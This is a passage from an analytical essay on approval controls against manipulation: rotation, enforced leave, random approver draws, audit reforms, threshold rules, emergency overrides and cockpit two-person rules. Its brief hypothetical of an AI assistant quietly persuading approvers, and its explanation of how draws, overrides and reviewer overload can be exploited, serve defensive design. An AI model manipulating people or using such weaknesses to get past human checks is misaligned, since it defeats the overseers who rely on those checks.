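Rotation reduced the amount firms offered in bribes and made officials who had taken a bribe less likely to do what the firm wanted. Abbink's article *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, published in 2004, reports the same two reductions.

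The figures for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with different students. Abbink's players also got a new random match every couple of minutes, and no workplace could rotate staff that thoroughly. The German government directive that prompted the research moved federal employees in vulnerable jobs every five years.

Later experiments mostly found that rotation made officials less corrupt, but their results differ on whether it deterred people from offering bribes. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour when paired with strangers. Germans playing the role of firms seemed to anticipate this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, but the effect on Chinese firms was not significant. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues,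 2021), where officials had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes, rotation did not change how many firms offered them, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. An Indonesian study, *An experiment on bribery, tenure duration, and punishment severity* (Nugroho, Winardi and colleagues, 2023), also linked fixed pairs to more bribery, and found that random pairing combined with fines could reduce the size of bribes.

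There is much less evidence from real offices. Bergin (2023), in *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, reviewed research on customs officers and found that support for rotation came almost entirely from economic models and laboratory experiments. One exception is a customs office in Cahul, Moldova, where the administration moved 80 percent of the staff in 2002 and reported that the office then collected more revenue in one week than in the whole previous month. This is the administration's own account of a single office, and the staff may have worked differently because they knew somebody was watching. Bergin also warns that unfair or careless rotation can increase corruption.

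Rotation reduces expertise, an effect the experiments did not model. Abbink noted that officials have to settle into each new job and need broader training. Inexperience in an approver is also a security risk. Suppose an experienced approver falls for 5 percent of deceptive requests and a newcomer for 15 percent. If they fail independently, two experienced approvers both fall for 0.25 percent and two newcomers for 2.25 percent, nine times as many. A company that replaced both approvers at once to prevent bribery could make itself much easier to deceive. If it staggered the moves so that each pair always had one experienced member, both approvers would fall for 0.75 percent of deceptive requests.

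Rotation also does little against persuasion that does not depend on the job. If an AI assistant has spent months changing what the head of the design office believes, and he uses the same assistant in his next post, moving him does not interrupt the persuasion. He may also pass the beliefs on to his new colleagues.

### Two weeks away from the desk

Banks use vacations as a short form of rotation, and lose less expertise because the usual person comes back. The controls the Minneapolis Fed looks for include annual two-week vacations without remote access to the bank's computer systems. The NCUA suggests vacations of at least five consecutive days for front-line, accounting and internal audit staff at credit unions that lack other electronic monitoring. It also recommends a trained back-up for each member of the accounting staff.

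Mandatory leave works against frauds that need constant attention. The loan officer who records his friend's missing instalments as received has to make a new false entry every month. If he is away when an instalment is due and can't make the entry remotely, his stand-in will see that no money has arrived. Two weeks with someone else in charge of Leeson's back office might also have exposed his secret accounts.

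The stand-in has to do the work, though, rather than let it wait until the officer returns. Leave also does little against a single act, because the engineer needs only a few seconds to copy the design file and can do it the week before her holiday.

An approver's leave also lets the company compare his decisions with a stand-in's. If he agreed to all of the last 200 requests and the stand-in refuses six out of 40 similar ones, the company has a reason to review the earlier approvals, though the stand-in may just be more cautious.

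### Three names drawn from fifty

Random selection makes it harder to target the right people. If the same three people always approve copies of the design file, a manipulator needs to persuade only those three, and he can spend a year on each. Suppose the company instead has a pool of 50 qualified approvers and draws three after each request arrives, all of whom must agree. If he has persuaded 10 of the 50, the chance that all three are among them is

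(10/50) × (9/49) × (8/48) ≈ 0.006

The protection weakens as he persuades more of the pool:

| Persuaded, out of 50 | All three drawn are persuaded | At least two of the three are |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 21% | 65% |
| 45 | 72% | 98% |

To have an even chance of getting a single request approved, he would have to persuade 40 people. If each person he approached had a 5 percent chance of reporting him, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent, compared with 14 percent for three fixed approvers.

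Random selection helps only because an attacker cannot concentrate his effort on the people who will be chosen. If one message reaches all 50 eligible approvers and persuades each with the same independent probability, say 30 percent, then any three of them will all be persuaded 2.7 percent of the time, whether the company picks them at random or names them in advance. An AI system that can argue with 50 people with little more effort than it needs for three therefore removes much of the advantage, and a shared assistant that misleads everyone removes all of it.

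The calculation also covers only one draw. If the engineer can resubmit a refused request and get three new approvers each time, then with 10 people persuaded, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0061)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.46

A refusal must therefore stand, and the company should record it against the file and the recipient so that the requester cannot get a new draw by rewording the request. Withdrawing a request after the draw should also count as a refusal, or the requester could keep withdrawing until they liked the names. These rules are not enough against someone who would accept any of 100 secret files, since each file gets its own first draw. But that person would collect dozens of refusals, so the company could stop them by investigating anyone whose requests fail repeatedly.

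A pool of 50 also requires 50 people who can judge the request. If only five people understand the design well enough, and the manipulator has persuaded three of them, he succeeds one time in ten when three approvers are drawn at random. Adding 45 colleagues who don't understand the design would lower the calculated chance, but most of the approvers would then be easier to fool.

Random selection can be combined with diversity. Suppose the pool consists of three groups of 17, 17 and 16 people with separate sources of information, and the company draws one person at random from each. If a misleading source has persuaded 30 people in two of the groups and nobody in the third, at least one of the three approvers will always be unpersuaded. If the company drew all three from the whole pool instead, there would be a 21 percent chance that all of them had been persuaded. If the 30 are spread evenly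 across the groups, that chance is about 22 percent even when drawing one person from each group, so the extra rule doesn't help.

### Auditors who could no longer be chosen

Random assignment also stops people from picking a lenient checker. The best field evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so the auditors were not independent even though they had a different employer from the plants' staff. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that an audit often cost less than the measurements would have, so some auditors had presumably not taken them. When independent technicians repeated the readings, they found that 29 percent of audits had falsely reported pollution below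 the legal limit.

The researchers and the state's pollution regulator divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed several things over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whereas plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
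- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. This suggests that the rules changed auditors' behaviour and did not merely attract more honest firms. The plants responded by polluting less, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

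The experiment cannot show how much of this came from random assignment, because the researchers introduced the changes together and had too few plants to test each separately. There is some evidence that the other changes had an effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old system after one of their readings at such a plant had recently been repeated, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

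They argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat readings give an auditor little reason to be honest if plants can still reward a reputation for leniency. A plant could undermine a higher fee with a side payment, especially if it could choose whom to pay. An auditor assigned at random will still skip the measurements if the fee does not cover them.

To copy all of the Gujarat audit reforms, a company would have a computer assign each reviewer, pay for the reviewer's time from a central budget instead of the requesting department's, and have someone repeat a sample of the reviews from the original evidence. Only the last step addresses honest mistakes. The reforms gave auditors reasons to report what they measured, but would not have helped an honest auditor with a faulty instrument.

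### Secret committees in Algorand

A random draw protects much less if the manipulator learns the approvers' names while they are still deciding. He then faces three known people again, although he has only hours to work on them. Chen and Micali (2016), in *Algorand*, designed a system to withstand an even faster attacker, who can take control of any participant instantly. The system is a public payment ledger in which small random committees of users agree on each new block of transactions.

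Each user's computer privately calculates whether it has been selected for the committee, using a verifiable random function. *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) describes the result as a credential that looks random and stays private until its owner reveals it, after which anyone can check it. A member reveals the credential only when sending a message. The attacker can then take over that member immediately, but cannot recall the message, which is already spreading through the network. A new committee, chosen in the same way, carries out the next step.

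This method also removes the need to trust whoever runs the draw. In a company, an administrator might rig the selection, or the engineer might influence it herself. Chen and Micali warn that if users could affect the draw by changing a payment in the previous block, an attacker with a thousandth of the money could ensure that every block's leader was a user he controlled. They therefore base the draw on a separate number designed to resist such influence. If a company's system based its draw on the wording of the request, the engineer could privately try different wordings until one selected three persuaded colleagues. If 10 of 50 colleagues were persuaded, this would take about 163 attempts on average.

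*Secret Quorums* (2024) argues that secret selection alone does not protect quorum members from a sufficiently fast attacker once they have revealed themselves, and proposes hiding their identities throughout the vote. In an office, a conscientious approver reveals that he was selected when he calls the engineer with a question. The approval system could pass on his question without his name, but he would lose the chance to hear how she answers.

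Algorand's guarantees also require honest users to hold two thirds of all the money or, where the system controls who may join, to make up two thirds of all users. *IRS* (2023) explains that an open system counts money rather than users because an attacker can create as many new accounts as he likes. A company knows who its staff are, but it should not count twenty copies of one AI model as twenty members of its pool of approvers.

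Enlarging the committee makes an honest majority more likely if most of the pool is honest, but less likely if most of it is not. With 10 of the 50 approvers persuaded, changing from a 2-of-3 rule to a 3-of-5 rule lowers the chance of a bad approval from 9.8 to 4.8 percent. With 30 persuaded, the same change raises it from 65 to 69 percent. If all the selected approvers must agree, a larger committee lowers the chance in both cases, although no selection method reduces the number of persuaded approvers in the pool.

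### Measuring approvers with false requests

False requests can test how reliable a whole pool of approvers is, as well as whether two approvers tend to fail together. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical paper in which the economist David Rahman proposed a similar test, secretly changing what an inspector should find and then checking whether he reports it. Duflo's team did not need to do this in Gujarat, because pollution varies on its own and repeat readings could show whether an auditor had measured it.

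At the manufacturer, the security team might write a request to copy the design file and attach a forged court order. The request would look ordinary to the approvers. If they all agreed, the server would record their approvals but not make the copy, and the team would then tell them about the test. Sending such requests to randomly chosen approvers would also help estimate how likely members of the whole pool are to approve them. If 12 out of 40 tests ended in approval, a randomly chosen member would have roughly a 30 percent chance of approving a similar request.

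It takes many tests to learn much about one person. An approver who falls for one forgery in ten still has about a 4 percent chance of passing 30 tests in a row. But frequent tests may keep people alert. If one real request in a thousand is bad, most approvers will hardly ever see one. Planting another 20 per thousand as tests raises the rate to about one in fifty, which gives approvers a reason to look.

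The company should also test approvers with requests it knows are sound. If it rewards only refusals, an approver can get a perfect score by refusing everything. The tests have to vary enough that nobody learns to recognize the security team's style. Approvers should report every suspicious request even if they think it is a test, since a real attack may look like one.

Planted requests are better at detecting approvers who are careless or gullible than those who act out of conviction. Suppose a manipulator has persuaded the head of the design office that a particular design endangers the public. The head may still catch every forged order for other files and score better than anyone else in the pool. Only a test about that design would reveal the problem, and to write one, the company would have to know what he had come to believe.

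## Thresholds, emergency overrides and the cost of refusal

An approver who refused every request would stop all the bad ones, but the manufacturer could not get any work done. Honest approvers also delay good requests, usually because they are ill, in a meeting or on a plane. Each required approver can also block a necessary action by mistake or because a manipulator wants it blocked. Staff notice these delays every week, but hardly anyone notices a theft that a rule prevented, so most of the pressure is to loosen the rule.

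### What a looser threshold costs

Suppose each approver is available and willing to approve a proper request 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. If three named people must all approve, the request succeeds with probability 0.9³, or about 73 percent. If any three of five will do, there are more ways to succeed:

- Exactly three approve: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.073
- Exactly four approve: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328
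- All five approve: 0.9⁵ = 0.590

These add up to about 99 percent. The table compares that gain with the loss of security, using the k-of-n risk formula for a manipulator who can try every approver and has a 0.1 probability of winning over each one.

| Rule | Proper requests completed | Bad requests approved | People he needs to force an action | People he needs to block one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
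| 1-of-1 | 90% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 2-of-2 | 81% | 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 73% | 0.1% | 3 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 97% | 2.8% | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 99% | 0.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 2-of-5 | 99.95% | 8.1% | 2 | 4 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1. With five approvers, each extra approval a company requires to make an action harder to force reduces by one the number of people needed to block it. The company can make the action harder both to force and to block only by adding approvers. 3-of-5 therefore does better than 2-of-2 on both proper and bad requests, though it needs five people who can judge the request.

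Whether to move from 3-of-3 to 3-of-5 depends on the cost of blocking a proper request and the cost of approving a bad one. Suppose the company gets 1,000 proper requests and one bad request a year. The looser rule avoids about 262 blocked requests a year and lets through one extra bad request about every 130 years. The change is worthwhile unless a bad approval costs more than about 35,000 times as much as a blocked request. If a blocked request costs $200 in lost time, the break-even point is about $7 million. Most supplier payments fall well below that, but a secret weapon design probably does not.

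These figures assume that absences are independent, which they often are not. If all five approvers go to the same conference, or the phone network fails, the spare approvers don't help. A common cause that makes everyone unreachable 2 percent of the time would limit any threshold rule to at most 98 percent availability.

### Always and never

American nuclear planners call their version of this conflict "always/never". A weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. A code lock that stops a rogue crew will also stop a loyal one if the code does not arrive.

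A Minuteman squadron can launch its missiles when two of its five underground crews vote to do so, so an enemy would have to disable four crews to prevent them from launching. This rule favors making sure an ordered launch can happen over preventing an unauthorized one. The enabling code restrains rogue crews without raising the threshold to three votes.

A government could also relax its authorization rules in a crisis, when always being able to respond seems more urgent. But a false report of an attack is easiest to believe during a crisis.

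### Breaking the glass

Companies and hospitals face a smaller version of the same problem, and many handle it with emergency access, which engineers call "break-glass" access after the pane over a fire alarm. A doctor might use it to open the record of another doctor's unconscious patient without waiting for approval, but others can find out that she did.

At the manufacturer, a break-glass rule might let any of six on-call engineers act alone when a server fails at night. Each should use a personal credential, because a shared password would not show who had used it. The system should prompt the engineer for a reason, alert the security team immediately, record every command somewhere the engineer cannot alter, and end the access after an hour. The next morning, someone who does not report to the engineer should compare the commands with the stated reason. Without this review, engineers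 will routinely use emergency access to avoid asking a colleague.

A manipulator will look for an emergency override. If the normal rule is 3-of-3 and he has an independent one-in-ten chance of persuading each approver, his chance of success is one in a thousand. If one engineer can override the rule, his chance is one in ten, however many approvers the rule normally requires. He only needs a reason why there is no time to ask anyone else. The caller with the forged court order might say that the company will be in contempt of court if it doesn't comply within 40 minutes.

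The morning review will probably expose an insider who uses emergency access to copy a secret file, but by then he will have the file. Emergency access is therefore much safer for reversible actions, such as restarting a server or freezing a payment. It is hard to think of an emergency that requires an engineer to copy a secret design to a portable drive, so the override should not allow it.

### The locked cockpit

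Airliners have an emergency override on the cockpit door. *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), by Spain's air accident investigators, CIAIAC, describes the system on an Airbus A321. A crew member outside types an ordinary code, which sounds a chime, and the pilots decide whether to open the door. If they don't respond, the crew member can enter an emergency code, which makes a more noticeable sound and unlocks the door after a delay. Someone inside can prevent this by setting a switch to "LOCK".

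The delay lets the crew reach pilots who have passed out, and the switch keeps out a hijacker who has forced someone to reveal the code. But the arrangement is safe only if whoever is inside can be trusted. The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, found that governments had required stronger doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 without fully considering a threat from inside the cockpit.

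On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit soon after the aircraft reached cruising altitude. His co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the cockpit door locked while people outside buzzed, called on the intercom and struck it. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA concluded that Lubitz had planned his suicide and may have rehearsed it that morning, when he selected similarly low altitudes while alone in the cockpit on the outbound flight.

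Airlines and regulators reacted within days. Fortune's *Airlines introduce two person cockpit rule after Alps crash* (2015) reported that Canada immediately required two crew members in the cockpit at all times, while the chief executive of Lufthansa, Germanwings' owner, saw no need for a change. Lufthansa reversed course the next day. Reuters' *In reversal, crash-hit Lufthansa agrees to two-crew in cockpit rule* (2015) noted that the rule was already mandatory in the United States. On 27 March the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended the rule across Europe.

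When one pilot left the cockpit, a flight attendant would usually take his place. This was a weaker protection than the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, because the remaining pilot could change altitude without the attendant's consent. But the attendant could open the door, and the BEA thought another person's presence might break a suicidal pilot's narrow focus. It also warned that pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft with another pilot in the cockpit.

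The BEA considered other ways to let a pilot back into the cockpit, such as a fingerprint reader, a key that the pilot takes when leaving, or a lavatory behind the secure door. It recommended no change to the doors because these designs would either weaken protection against hijackers or add cost with little or no security benefit.

### Why airlines dropped the rule, and why it came back

Opinion on the two-person rule was divided from the start. The German aviation industry association's *Task Force on Airline Safety* (BDL, November 2015) concluded that the rule increased safety and that airlines could compensate for any added risks, but the pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested abolishing it.

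EASA's *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016) found much the same hostility. Individual pilots gave 86 percent of the 3,784 responses, so the agency built a smaller sample that gave more weight to airlines, authorities and trade associations. Of the 268 respondents in that sample, 81 thought the measures effective and appropriate, 165 did not, and 22 had no opinion. Those who saw new risks mentioned security, distraction, and more work and stress for cabin crew. EASA cautioned that the results might not represent the industry. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how often anything went wrong.

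In July 2016 EASA let each airline decide, based on its own risk assessment, whether to require two people in the cockpit. German airlines announced in April 2017 that they would drop the rule. According to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017), they argued that the rule made the door open more often and more conspicuously, and that an attendant in the cockpit could not help passengers in an emergency. They also cited 1,074 hijackings since 1931, compared with four pilot suicides. Swiss, another Lufthansa airline, also objected to the door opening more often and for longer, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss airline stops two-person cockpit rule*.

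The hijacking figures do little to support the concern about the door, though the concern is reasonable. Many of those hijackings happened before airlines had reinforced doors, and the rule could affect only attacks that depended on an extra opening of the door. FlightGlobal reported that an EASA task force had found no evidence of any incident caused by giving cabin crew temporary access to the cockpit. The airlines were also comparing hijacking only with suicide, although a pilot can become dangerous without intending harm.

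On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa captain went to the lavatory during a flight from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board. Thirty-six seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot had a seizure. He pressed a rudder pedal hard, switched off a flight control computer and did not answer air traffic control. The captain came back about eight minutes after leaving, got no answer to several entry requests and used the emergency code, which would have unlocked the door after a delay. Before the delay ran out, the co-pilot, pale and sweating, managed to open the door himself.

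The autopilot had kept the aircraft on course, unsupervised, for about ten minutes. In two other cases that CIAIAC found, a pilot who suddenly became incapacitated disconnected the autopilot, but a second pilot was there to take over. The Lufthansa co-pilot had moved a switch on the central pedestal, where the door switch is. If he had knocked the door switch to "LOCK", the emergency code might not have worked.

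CIAIAC thought a second person could have recognized the seizure, raised the alarm and let the captain in quickly. In May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restored the original recommendation, mainly because a pilot might become incapacitated. The agency now judged that the rule had not introduced risks greater than those it reduced. It based this on experience in countries such as the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that had kept the rule.

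EASA also addressed the earlier complaints by telling airlines to keep door openings short, train the attendant, and leave senior cabin crew in the cabin. The recommendation is still not mandatory, and a national authority can accept an alternative if the airline documents that it is equally safe. Lufthansa also had a risk assessment in 2024, so the recommendation's effect depends largely on whether authorities examine these documents critically.

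### When requests multiply

A flight attendant can leave the cabin for a few minutes without much harm, but an approver's workload can grow until the check provides very little protection. Suppose the engineer's colleague has three hours a day for code review and needs 30 minutes to review a change properly, so he can handle six a day. If the engineers start using an AI tool and submit 18 a day, he must either spend ten minutes on each or let the queue grow by 60 changes every working week. His manager will notice a growing queue but probably not the problems he misses by hurrying.

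Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of harmful changes when he spends 30 minutes on each change, and 40 percent when he spends ten. If the number of changes triples and the same share are harmful, he misses 60 percent of three times as many harmful changes instead of 20 percent, so nine times as many get through. The engineer who submits the AI's code may not have read it closely either. The record would then show an author and a reviewer, although the reviewer was the first person to examine the code.

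Anthropic found that Claude Code users were a weak check on the tool's commands, which suggests that this danger is real, though the finding comes from one company and covers commands, not whole code changes. The children's hospital that required double checks for most doses is a similar warning, because almost all of those checks were primed.

A manipulator can deliberately overload approvers by sending 50 harmless requests before the one he cares about. A company can reduce this risk by letting fixed rules settle routine requests, so that approvers see fewer of them, and by limiting how many requests each person can submit. Limiting how many requests each approver handles in a day works less well, because the rest have to wait and the manipulator can use the flood to block legitimate work.

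### Whether silence means yes or no

Another way to reduce delay is to let an action proceed unless someone objects. The action then goes ahead even if an approver never opens the request, whereas ordinary multi-party authorization would block it.

Suppose each reviewer looks at a request in time 60 percent of the time, spots a bad one 90 percent of the time when he looks, and never objects to a sound one. If the reviewers act independently:

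| Rule | Sound requests that proceed in time | Bad requests that proceed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer must approve | 60% | 6% |
| Three reviewers must all approve | 22% | 0.02% |
| One reviewer may object | 100% | 46% |
| Any of three reviewers may object | 100% | 10% |

Adding reviewers to an objection rule improves security without slowing sound requests. But even with three reviewers, the rule lets through more bad requests than requiring one approval does. It is also easier to attack because a manipulator does not have to convince anyone. He can submit the request the evening before a public holiday and hope nobody reads it.

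The cockpit door's emergency code opens the door unless someone inside refuses. This lets the captain in when the pilot inside is unconscious, but it also let a pilot like Lubitz keep everyone out. Requiring his approval to open the door would have been no better, since he could have withheld it. The two-person rule helps because it keeps a second person in the cockpit with the pilot.

A company can set the default for each action based on which mistake it could undo. Copying the design file should wait for approval, because nobody can recall a copy. Cutting off a login that someone may have stolen should happen at once, because the worst likely result of a mistake is a lost afternoon of work. The manufacturer could let any one security officer suspend the engineer's access but require two people to restore it. A manipulator who fooled that officer could stop the engineer from working but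 would not get the file.
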